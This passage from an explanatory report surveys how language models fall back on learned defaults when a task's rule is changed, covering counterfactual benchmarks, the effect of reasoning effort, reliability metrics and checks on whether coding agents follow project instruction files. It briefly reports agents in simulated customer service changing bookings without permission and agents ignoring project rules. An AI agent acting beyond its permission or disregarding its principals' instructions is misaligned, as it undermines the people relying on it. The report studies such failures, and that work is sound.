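Ending a quotation differently takes almost no skill, so tests with memorised text measure little besides habit. In much of an agent's work, the habit is a way of solving a problem rather than a string of words. To test that kind of habit, a tester creates a *counterfactual task* by changing one rule of a task the model does well, so that the usual answer is wrong. For example, the tester can ask the model to add in base 9 instead of base 10. The procedure is the same, but adding as usual gives the wrong sum.

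### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars of different sizes. Suppose the jars hold 12, 50 and 5 litres and the target is 28. You can fill the 50-litre jar, then pour off 12 litres once and 5 litres twice. Suppose that, after several problems with the same solution, the next one has jars of 14, 32 and 4 litres and a target of 10. The practised method still works, since 32 − 14 − 4 − 4 = 10, but it is quicker to fill the 14-litre jar and pour off 4. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) recounts that people in Luchins's experiments kept using the complicated method when a simpler one was available, which psychologists call a *mental set*.

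Reason calls a rule "strong-but-wrong" when people apply it out of habit where it doesn't fit. Applying such a rule is a mistake rather than a slip, because the person chose the method and carried it out as planned. Altered tasks may therefore catch a different error from tests with memorised text, where a model can have the right plan and still produce the familiar words.

In the jar problem above, the long, practised method still works but is inefficient. To produce an error, a tester has to choose numbers for which that method fails. With jars of 14, 40 and 4 litres and a target of 10, for example, it leaves 18 litres in the largest jar.

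Luchins's participants also picked up their habit during the session, whereas a model's defaults come from training. Haq and colleagues tested whether a habit would form within a session in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, using twelve sums. Six needed full addition, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, and six had a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the 7s. A mental set should make models miss the shortcut more often after working through the long sums. When the models reasoned step by step, they took three steps in either order, and their accuracy on the shortcut sums was the same or higher after the long ones. Haq and colleagues interpreted the extra steps as a mental set, but an effect of practice should depend on the order. With only six sums of each type, a single answer changes accuracy by 17 percentage points, so the experiment could hardly have detected a small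 effect.

### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of counterfactual tasks for language models. The researchers took eleven tasks that models could do reasonably well and changed a rule in each. The table shows results for GPT-4, which reasoned step by step on every task except writing programs. Where the researchers tried several alterations to a task, the table shows one.

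| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a program's result | Positions count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Writing a program | Positions count from 1, not 0 | 82.5% | 40.5% | Same check |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Object comes before verb | 76.0% | 66.0% | 95.0% |
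| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Giving objects' coordinates | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Drawing an object with code | Object upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| Fingering guitar chords | Two strings retuned | 42.5% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Recalling a note from a melody | Different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
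| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Rule for the number reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 did worse on the altered version every time. On the altered chess task, it judged openings little better than guessing, which would score 50 per cent.

The comprehension check separates a model that misunderstood the new rule from one that understood it but went back to the old one. It uses a much simpler question that has different answers under the two rules. For base 9, which has no digit 9, the question is which number comes next. The number after 48 is 50 in base 9, but 49 in base 10. GPT-4 got 90 per cent of these right, so misunderstanding might explain roughly ten of the sixty points it lost on addition. Misunderstanding is much harder to rule out for other models. GPT-3.5's accuracy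 at working out programs' results fell from 54.0 to 10.6 per cent, but it passed only 25.9 per cent of the checks, so it may never have understood the rule.

The check for drawing is unusually informative because it is part of the same picture. Wu and colleagues asked for an object and a line at the top of the canvas, all drawn upside down. GPT-4 nearly always moved the line to the bottom but often left the house or penguin upright. By the definitions used for people, this looks more like a slip than a mistake, though drawing one line is far easier than drawing a house upside down.

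Accuracy alone does not show whether a wrong answer is an override, because it counts all wrong answers the same. In base 9, for example, 38 + 45 is 84. An answer of 83 matches ordinary base-10 addition. An answer of 74 suggests that the model applied the new rule but failed to carry, and 76 suggests that it converted both numbers to base 10, added them correctly and never converted the sum back.

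The results for writing programs make it possible to roughly separate errors from ignoring a new rule from errors in applying it. Wu and colleagues invented a language called ThonPy, which is Python except that it counts positions from 1. Position 4 of "qrstu" is therefore "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. The table covers the 53 problems for which the standard Python solution would fail in ThonPy, where accuracy fell by 42 points. Over all 164 problems, accuracy fell from 87.4 to 68.2 per cent, which implies a fall from about 90 to 81 per cent on the other 111. The standard solution still passes on those 111, so a model that ignored the new rule would have lost little accuracy. The loss of eight or nine points there probably comes from failed attempts to apply the rule.

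### Is the altered task just harder?

These models may have done worse because the altered tasks are harder, or because the models had less training on them. Wu and colleagues concede part of this. Base 11 has an extra digit to reason about, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average. A model that recalls a melody in its original key and then shifts the note has two steps instead of one.

Some of their findings fit this reading well. GPT-4 added better in base 16 (74.0 per cent) and base 8 (60.2 per cent), which are common in computing, than in base 11 (56.5 per cent) or base 9 (38.6 per cent). On the map task it scored 71 per cent when north and south were swapped and 23 per cent when east and west were, possibly because some plotting libraries already measure vertical position from the top down. But the log-odds account also predicts that the model will fail more often when the correct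 answer is unusual, so these differences do not show which explanation is right.

GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 sums rose to 88.4 per cent when the prompt included sixteen worked examples. The examples may have taught it the procedure, or they may have made the instruction harder to override, so the improvement does not show why it made more errors without them.

A better test is to make the same change to items with strong defaults and items with weak ones, then compare the results. The drawing task comes close, because a house has a usual orientation and many other objects do not.

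| GPT-4's drawings | Usual version | Flipped | Turned 90 degrees | Turned 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with a usual way up | 93.1% | 44.0% | 21.3% | 41.2% |
| Objects without one | 76.2% | 58.0% | 69.8% | 63.3% |

Objects with a usual way up (first row) lost 49 to 72 points, while objects without one (second row) lost 6 to 18. If the losses came only from the difficulty of drawing rotated objects, they should be similar in both rows. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since only objects with a usual way up can fail for pointing the wrong way. Even so, the second row gives a rough estimate of how much the change harmed the drawing itself, and most of the loss in the first row is in addition to that.

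Another approach is to make the altered task easier than the original. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, collected 97 well-known puzzles and removed the difficulty from each with a small edit. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because the other two colours would both have to reach zero, which would make their numbers equal. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by 0 or 3, so two colours can become equal only if their starting difference is a multiple of 3, and the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

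The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Models that did well on the hard puzzles did much worse on the easy ones, often because they reused steps from the hard solution. Greater difficulty cannot explain the drop, at least if the edited puzzles are easier for models as well as for people.

Malek and colleagues tested this by moving 64 of the easy puzzles to a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. Every model they tested did better on the altered puzzles than on the easy puzzles in their familiar wording. The models could therefore do more of the reasoning than their results on the familiar wording showed.

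Changing a problem's setting does not usually improve models' accuracy. When Avena and colleagues disguised classic probability paradoxes but kept their structure, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent. Familiar wording seems to raise accuracy when the remembered solution is right and lower it when that solution is wrong. One would expect this reversal if models relied on a learned default, and difficulty alone does not easily explain it.

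People also find such puzzles easier than models do. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse than people on the variants, often repeating the original puzzle's solution. The comparison with people is weaker evidence than the change of setting, because a puzzle that is easy for people can still be hard for a model.

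Both readings can be true at once, and how much each explains varies by task, as it did in the inverted optimisation problems of Duchnowski and colleagues. A tester therefore still has to count the answers that match the default.

### School problems with a changed condition

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test that pairs simple problems with altered versions that look almost the same. In one original, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Seventeen people collected the originals from the internet, mostly from brain-teaser collections on blogs and sets of children's reasoning puzzles, and wrote the alterations. They had to change the wording as little as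 possible while making the old solution useless, so changing a number was not enough.

The test has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. Each model answered every problem five times. Across all models, the average score on the text problems fell by 52 points.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, right at least once in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 43.0% |
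| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without long reasoning | 77.3% | 26.8% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 13.2% | 23.4% |

The last column shows that the failures were concentrated in particular problems. If o1 had an independent 30 per cent chance of success on every try, it would have solved about 83 per cent of the problems at least once. It solved 43 per cent, so it failed every time on more than half of them. This is the pattern to expect from a strong-but-wrong rule, where the model picks the same unsuitable method whenever it sees the problem. But a very strong default could produce the same pattern through slips, and some problems may just have been too hard.

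Yan and colleagues considered whether the models mistook the changed words for typos. They told the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally, but the average gap narrowed only to 47 points.

Problems that have no answer explain part of the gap. The altered text problems include 32 of these, and o1 recognised that they had no answer in only 14 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in only 3 per cent. Leaving them out raises the two models' scores on altered problems to about 34 and 28 per cent, still far below their scores on the originals.

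At least one altered problem also has a questionable answer key. In the original, four people who need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim across a river share one swimming ring that carries two at a time, and they must all cross within 17 minutes. To do so, they have to bring the ring back twice. In the altered version, the first three can swim without the ring, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes. Yan and colleagues describe o1 as tricked because it still brought the ring back. But the time limit is still 17 minutes, and the old plan meets it. As in Luchins's experiments, the practised method is slower but gives a correct result, so o1's answer should not count as an override.

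The marking would probably not correct such a case, because Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the answers and instructed it never to question the answer key. They had found that without this instruction it tended to question the altered problem instead of the answer, apparently because of the same habit the test was meant to detect.

### One problem and its controls

Another pair from RoR-Bench includes a problem about a boat that travels at 15 kilometres an hour in still water, on a river whose current flows at 3 kilometres an hour. The boat takes 8 hours to travel downstream from A to B, and the task is to find how long the return takes. The distance is (15 + 3) × 8 = 144 kilometres, and the boat returns at 15 − 3 = 12 kilometres an hour, so the answer is 12 hours.

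In the altered version, the boat *drifts* for the 8 hours. It moves only as fast as the current, so it covers 24 kilometres and the return takes 2 hours. When Yan and colleagues gave this version to o1 in English, it answered 12 hours. A wrong number can usually be traced to the working that produced it.

| Answer | Probable working | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3 × 8 = 24, then 24 ÷ 12 | The model followed the altered condition |
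| 12 hours | 18 × 8 = 144, then 144 ÷ 12 | An override |
| 9 hours 36 minutes | 18 × 8 = 144, then 144 ÷ 15 | The model treated the boat as sailing, then forgot the current on the way back |
| 1 hour 36 minutes | 3 × 8 = 24, then 24 ÷ 15 | The model accepted that the boat drifted, then forgot the current on the way back |
| A question about whether the engine was off | None | The model noticed the change and was unsure what it meant |

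A program that checked only for the usual answer would miss the third row, where the model reverted to the familiar method and then made an unrelated error. It would correctly exclude the fourth row, which is only a calculation error.

An answer of 12 hours matches the default but doesn't show what kind of error the model made. OpenAI's published summary of o1's reasoning includes the two speeds and the 8 hours but leaves out the drifting, so the plan started from a wrong understanding of the situation. This suggests a mistake, although a summary can omit things that were in the full reasoning.

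The tester can then run a few related questions, each many times:

| Version | Right answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The boat spends 8 hours *travelling* from A to B | 12 hours | The default, and the ability to do the usual problem |
| The boat spends 8 hours *drifting* from A to B | 2 hours | How often the default wins |
| The boat drifts for 8 hours *with its engine off* | 2 hours | Whether a plainer condition is enough |
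| How far does a boat drift in 8 hours in this current? | 24 kilometres | Understanding of the new condition |
| A toy robot stands on a belt moving at 3 metres a minute for 8 minutes, then walks back against it at a walking speed of 15 | 2 minutes | The same logic without the familiar story |

If a model correctly states that the boat drifts 24 kilometres and solves the robot problem, but answers 12 hours for the drifting boat, it has the necessary ability. If it also fails with the robot, the altered problem may be too hard for it. Results from Yan and colleagues hint at what the plainer condition might do. When the problem used "drifting" or "floating" alone, o1 gave the usual answer, but it detected the change when both words appeared. These were single conversations, so chance could explain the difference.

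### Conventions from later training

Base 10, the standard chess board and the boat problem are all common in pretraining data. Later training adds other conventions, such as tidy layout and comments in code, and a model can learn them so thoroughly that it follows them even when a user asks for something else.

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built a test around such conventions. Drawing on their experience with the people who write training answers, they listed what those answers have in common and wrote instructions that require the opposite. The test has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives scores on the English half.

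| Type of instruction | Example | o3, high reasoning | Claude 4 Opus, thinking | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice question whose options are all wrong | 56.7% | 29.6% | 51.9% |
| Intentional textual flaws | Answer in three sentences with one, two and three typing errors | 88.4% | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Code without comments | Write a database command and add no comments | 82.9% | 80.1% | 82.9% |
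| Unconventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice with no list and no separate paragraphs | 68.4% | 47.5% | 44.8% |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right | 78.9% | 90.3% | 30.8% |
| Instructional induction | Say how far two runners go on a 400-metre path, given their speeds | 70.6% | 61.9% | 52.0% |
| Instructions changed midway | Withdraw several requests and ask how many sides a triangle has | 84.6% | 61.1% | 56.2% |
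| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a passage that credits a Sherlock Holmes novel to H. G. Wells | 82.1% | 85.2% | 64.2% |
| All types | | 75.7% | 67.2% | 50.3% |

The o3 model scored highest. Ordinary instruction-following scores did not predict results on this test well, since one Qwen3 model ranked fifth on the standard IFEval test and fifteenth here.

Models overrode instructions most clearly when asked to give wrong answers deliberately. When a prompt asked for only one correct answer out of five, Doubao 1.6 gave five correct ones. DeepSeek V3.1 scored zero on such prompts in English. Models did much better when asked to write code without comments, and none scored below 61 per cent in English. Developers can therefore expect most models to leave out comments after a single direct request, though an agent on a long task may behave differently.

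Extra reasoning helped on some types of task and hurt on others. When Zhang and colleagues used the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model, its score rose from 22 to 58 per cent on deliberately wrong answers but fell from 35 to 6 per cent on question correction. Its overall score rose from 40 to 54 per cent.

Several of the published failures are not overrides. Claude was asked to put one, two and three typing errors in successive sentences, and it put four in the last. It had plainly stopped defaulting to correct spelling, but it miscounted. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was told to avoid "bullet point format" and wrote a numbered list, which some readers would accept. Question correction, on which models did worst, usually involves no explicit instruction that a default could override. In one example, Claude worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, saw that this was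 not among the options, and picked 45. That is a bad answer, but no instruction told Claude to reject the question.

The eight types also mix defaults with different origins. A model that names Arthur Conan Doyle as the novel's author may be repeating a fact from pretraining, or following a habit of correcting false statements that it learned in later training. The runners' problem resembles school exercises that are common on the web. Even bullet points and code comments appear in web text, so their inclusion in this test does not prove that later training taught them.

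If a model's developers publish both the pretrained and finished versions, a tester can check whether a default, such as answering in lists, comes from pretraining or later training. The tester gives both versions the same request for advice, without specifying a layout, and counts the lists. The pretrained version may need the start of an answer to continue from, since it does not reliably answer questions. If it usually writes plain paragraphs and the finished version writes lists, the default comes from later training. If both write lists, pretraining was probably enough to produce it. Developers often revise later training between releases, so a team that relies on a model dropping such a convention should repeat the count whenever it switches versions.

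## Choosing a model and a reasoning budget

Before rewriting any instructions, a team can switch to a stronger model or let its current one reason for longer. Many providers sell models of several sizes, with an *effort* setting that controls roughly how much a model writes before it answers. Stronger models fail less often on easy tasks. Some reasoning helps a great deal on text tasks, but further reasoning often helps little and sometimes makes results worse.

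### Reasoning as attention at the point of choice

A reasoning trace may help a model in some of the ways that attention helps people at the point where two routines diverge. Writing "this project uses pnpm" just before choosing a command should make an agent less likely to choose npm, though it doesn't guarantee pnpm.

Results in *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which studies words that people usually take to mean more than they literally do, fit this account. For example, "Some elephants are mammals" is literally true, but it suggests that other elephants are not. In most of the tested models, thinking weakened the usual reading of "some", of "or", or of both. That helps when a prompt asks for literal truth, but not when the writer meant the words in the usual way.

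An informal test of the car-wash question suggests the same. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (chorrocks, May 2026) reported that every GPT model failed the question with thinking off and all but GPT-5.4 passed with thinking on.

Models do not always reason more where it would help. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compares straight-line reasoning with backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step to check or redo it. Backtracking improved results on counterfactual arithmetic, but the models did too little of it by default. They backtracked too much on factual questions, which lowered their accuracy. Their choice of strategy followed irrelevant words in the question more closely than the structure of the problem.

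### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes a search for tasks on which reasoning models do worse the longer they reason. The simplest task is to count the fruits you have when you have an apple and an orange, so the answer is always 2. Before the question, the prompt includes irrelevant material, either statements full of numbers, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code.

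The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In some runs they set a budget, using phrases such as "think harder" and a token limit for Claude and DeepSeek models, and the built-in effort levels for OpenAI's. In others they set no budget, sampled five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

| Distractors | Source of the extra length | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o3 |
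|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Larger budget | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Little change | Little change |
| Numbers | Model's own choice | Similar fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors | Slight fall |
| Python code | Larger budget | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Little change | Improved |
| Python code | Model's own choice | Smaller fall | Little change | Improved with one distractor, unclear with more |

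Most of these errors look more like what Norman called data-driven activation, and are probably not overrides. The misleading material was in the prompt, and there is no evidence that the models usually give these wrong answers.

Another set of 812 trivial questions comes closer to an override, because each is phrased like a famous paradox. One mentions a room of people with a 50.7 per cent chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Models typically began by remarking that the problem resembled the Birthday Paradox, then tried to apply its complicated solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as their reasoning got longer, whether the researchers set the budget or the model chose the length. When o3 chose its own length, its accuracy stayed fairly stable.

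Adding distractors to these questions made the models more accurate, with the largest gain for o3. Distractors should make a question harder, so they most likely helped by hiding its resemblance to the paradox. Malek and colleagues saw much the same when they moved altered puzzles to an unfamiliar setting. These errors are mistakes rather than slips, because the traces set out the wrong solution as the plan.

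The counting tasks favour short reasoning by design. Models got nearly all of them right with little or no reasoning, so more reasoning could hardly improve accuracy. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as models reasoned for longer.

Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct default. The researchers asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including eight or sixteen example students with their actual grades in the prompt largely corrected this.

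### Long traces as a cause or a symptom

DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the counting task fell steeply only when the model chose how long to reason. Comparing those runs cannot show that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes this explanation, in which short answers come from runs that start on the right path and long ones come from runs that start badly and have difficulty recovering.

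Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the effect of longer answers from the effect of a larger reasoning budget. They measured how much of a model's error came from inconsistent answers and how much from giving the same wrong answer each time. For each question in a hard science test, they compared the longer half of a model's answers with the shorter half. The longer answers were about as accurate but much less consistent. Setting a larger budget, however, raised accuracy, and it made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

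Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting tasks is harder to explain as a symptom, because it also occurred when the researchers set the budget. But the instruction to think harder changed the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning. Such instructions also don't reliably control the length. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning when told not to, which is another example of a default overriding an instruction. A tester should therefore use the provider's effort setting if there is one, and record how many tokens the model wrote.

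Distractors that resemble the question seem to lower scores the most. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant material to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the added text was written to resemble the question, but only to 70.8 with random documents. As the resemblance grew, models reasoned for longer and did worse. The resemblance could have caused both the longer reasoning and the lower scores, so this too is weak evidence against long reasoning.

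Lee and colleagues found that giving the models search and calculation tools improved their scores on clean inputs but lowered them on noisy ones. They suggest that agents rely on whatever their tools return and carry conclusions based on distractors into later steps. A project's old setup guide, full of npm commands, is one such distractor.

### Easy questions in November 2026

The models in the counting study date from 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a more current picture. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

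The exam distinguishes being able to answer from answering reliably. If a model gets c of n runs right, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If five of six runs are right, pass@4 is 100 per cent but pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 per cent. If three of the six are right, pass@4 is still 100 per cent but pass^4 is zero. Someone who can pick the best of several attempts may care about pass@k, but an agent that acts on its first answer every time needs a high pass^k.

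The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 per cent of single runs correctly. Its chance of getting a whole family right, meaning all 16 runs (four on each of four questions), averaged 92.4 per cent. If its errors had been equally likely on every run, that figure would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 per cent. The actual figure was higher because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

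Only some of the wrong answers resemble overrides. An automated judge, Claude Fable 5.2, found that in 8 per cent of the 5,552 wrong runs the model had answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. That is about 444 runs:

444 / 58,752 runs in total = 0.76 per cent, or about 1 in 130

The 8 per cent probably understates how often models give the familiar answer to an altered question, because most of the questions had no familiar version. More than half included an image, and visual errors accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong runs. However, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while the questions were being prepared, which makes failures more common than in everyday use. The figure is also approximate, because the judge classified one wrong answer for each pairing of model and question and applied that classification to the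 rest.

Stronger models generally did better. The chance of getting a whole family right ranged from 18.6 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, to 92.4 per cent for Astra. Kelly and colleagues do not break down the familiar-version errors by model, but Astra made them in at most 2.2 per cent of its runs, since that was its total error rate. Flash-Lite's total error rate was 31 per cent.

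Small models also made more errors that look like slips. The judge found 132 failures in carrying out simple text procedures, and 111 came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

A more expensive or larger model may still not perform better. Gemini 4 Neon scored above Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, although the margins of error overlap. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one on questions about images. When the models reasoned step by step, 96 of these reversals remained. Part of the drop came from the smaller models getting worse, and some reversals would probably have disappeared on any rerun, because chance helps produce the most striking cases.

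In another test by Hou and colleagues, which required holding back a response, models with at least 27 billion parameters never responded when they should not have, whereas people did so 21 per cent of the time.

Switching providers may not fix a specific error. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused hardly any errors. A team whose agent keeps making the same error should therefore test the new model on the exact situation that causes it.

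### Where extra effort helped

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at low effort. The table shows some of the results, with low effort before the arrow and the highest tested setting after it. Token counts are not comparable between providers.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Right on one try | Whole family right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 94.9% → 97.8% | 74.3% → 92.4% |
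| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 96.9% → 96.8% | 86.8% → 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 90.9% → 95.6% | 63.1% → 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 252 → 5,162 | 89.3% → 91.2% | 61.1% → 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 79.3% → 91.7% | 35.3% → 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 752 → 13,351 | 68.7% → 83.6% | 10.9% → 41.6% |

The gains from high effort depended heavily on the kind of task. On Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort raised the family score for mathematical and algorithmic tasks from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but raised the vision score only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1 to 47.9 per cent, though with only 51 vision families, some of that drop could be chance.

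One category is close to a test of overrides. In its 13 families, models must follow strict prohibitions or formatting rules that go against their natural output. More reasoning effort raised the family score in this category by an average of 28.5 percentage points across the 18 models, the second-largest gain of any category. This is the best current evidence that reasoning helps a model follow an instruction that conflicts with its habits.

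These results are mostly compatible with those from the counting tasks. Much of the benefit in the exam came from going from almost no reasoning to some. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 8.0 per cent of families right every time with no reasoning, 36.6 per cent with about 1,000 tokens, and 44.7 per cent with about 3,500. Neon already wrote 787 tokens at low effort and gained nothing from writing more. Haiku is an exception, since it wrote about as much as Neon at low effort but still gained a lot from writing more.

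Reasoning also helps with some tasks more than others. Reversing a string or sorting a list takes several steps, and a model that writes them down makes fewer errors. Counting an apple and an orange takes hardly any steps, so further reasoning mainly gives the model more chances to use the irrelevant numbers. With an altered riddle, reasoning could help or hurt. A model may notice the changed condition as it reasons, or it may work through the famous solution in detail, as several did in the tests by Jang and colleagues.

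It is unclear how much this problem has diminished in newer models. Kelly and colleagues classified wrong answers only at the highest effort settings, so their results do not show whether more reasoning reduced familiar-version errors. Model families also respond differently to longer reasoning, which *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to their later training. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2026) found that raising effort on GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models did not improve accuracy on basic mathematics.

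Even within instruction following, reasoning can help with one constraint and harm another. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on a standard test, with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the overall pass rate by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10 to 20 per cent of prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Models got better at constraints that need planning, such as counts and structure across a whole answer, and worse at those that demand an exact form in one place. Thinking also changed the length of the answers, which explained much, but not all, of the loss on exact form.

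An exact command such as `pnpm add` might belong to the group that got worse. But Senthil Kumar defined the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, and these models are small by current standards, so a team should treat this as a reason to test its own case.

### Small rates in long tasks

A failure rate below 1 per cent may do little harm in a chatbot, whose user sees each answer and can ask again, but an agent may make hundreds of choices before anyone checks them. If errors are independent, an override rate of 0.76 per cent would cause at least one error in 53 per cent of tasks with 100 conflicts between instruction and default. Keeping 95 per cent of those tasks free of such errors would require a rate of about 1 in 2,000. If errors are instead concentrated in a few situations, as in the exam, most tasks will have none, but the same error will recur in some projects.

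Agents show the same gap between ability and reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents, five times on each task. Over two years of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run, although reasoning models were generally more reliable than others. In simulated customer service, rule violations such as changing a booking without permission were much less common with the newest models.

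In one study, smaller models often behaved more consistently than larger ones. This does not make them safer, because the study scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always fails, for example by running npm every time it is told not to, scores as high as one that always succeeds.

The pattern of failures should influence the choice of remedy. Suppose two models each follow their instructions in 97 per cent of runs across 100 situations. Model A always fails in three of the situations, while model B fails 3 per cent of the time in each. Averaged over the situations, pass^4 is 97 per cent for A and about 89 per cent for B. A majority vote over several runs would remove nearly all of B's errors and none of A's. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, its inconsistent errors decreased but its consistent ones did not. They add that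 voting is often impractical for agents, since an action in the world may be hard to undo.

To choose a setting, a team can rerun the agent from a saved context a few hundred times at each effort level on each candidate model. It can then reasonably choose the cheapest setting beyond which the override rate stops falling. A few hundred runs can detect an override rate of 5 per cent, but showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 2,000 would take nearly 6,000 runs without an override.

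## Checking whether coding agents follow project instructions

A team can rerun an agent hundreds of times from one saved context, but few teams will do that for every line of an instruction file. Checking the agent's finished work takes less effort. Coding agents usually save their changes as *commits*, which record the changed files and a short message. A program can compare those files with the project's rules.

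*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular GitHub projects and found that 26.3 per cent had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to coding agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents follow these instructions. It linked 621 versions of the files to 6,541 commits that GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made while those versions were in force.

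### From a sentence to a check

Voria and colleagues turned each instruction into a small script that takes a commit and returns true or false:

1. A language model split the context files into 14,902 candidate instructions.
2. It kept those that were explicit (stated outright), actionable (naming something concrete for an agent to do) and observable (leaving evidence in the files). An instruction to run a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the commit can look the same whether or not the agent ran it.
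3. For each remaining instruction, the model described the evidence to look for, such as every new or changed method name being in camelCase.
4. A second model wrote ten candidate scripts for each description, and ten tests. Each test was a pair of invented commits, one that follows the instruction and one that breaks it. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two tests and another script passed at least 60 per cent of the same ones.
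5. They ran each accepted script on the commits that touched a relevant type of file, so a rule about Python names applied only to commits with Python files.

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 |
| Explicit | 10,324 |
| Explicit and actionable | 8,726 |
| Explicit, actionable and observable | 6,552 |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 |
| With at least one commit to check | 2,053 |

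The 2,053 instructions in the last row are 14 per cent of those in the first, and they are not a random sample. About four-fifths of them concern how to write code, tests or documentation. Instructions about building and running a project mostly dropped out because they leave no evidence in the files.

A team can write a check by hand for any rule it cares about. The pnpm rule is a convenient example because npm records library versions in `package-lock.json` and pnpm records them in `pnpm-lock.yaml`, so a commit usually shows which tool the agent used. The team should first try the check on invented commits with known answers:

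| What the commit does | Right result |
|---|---|
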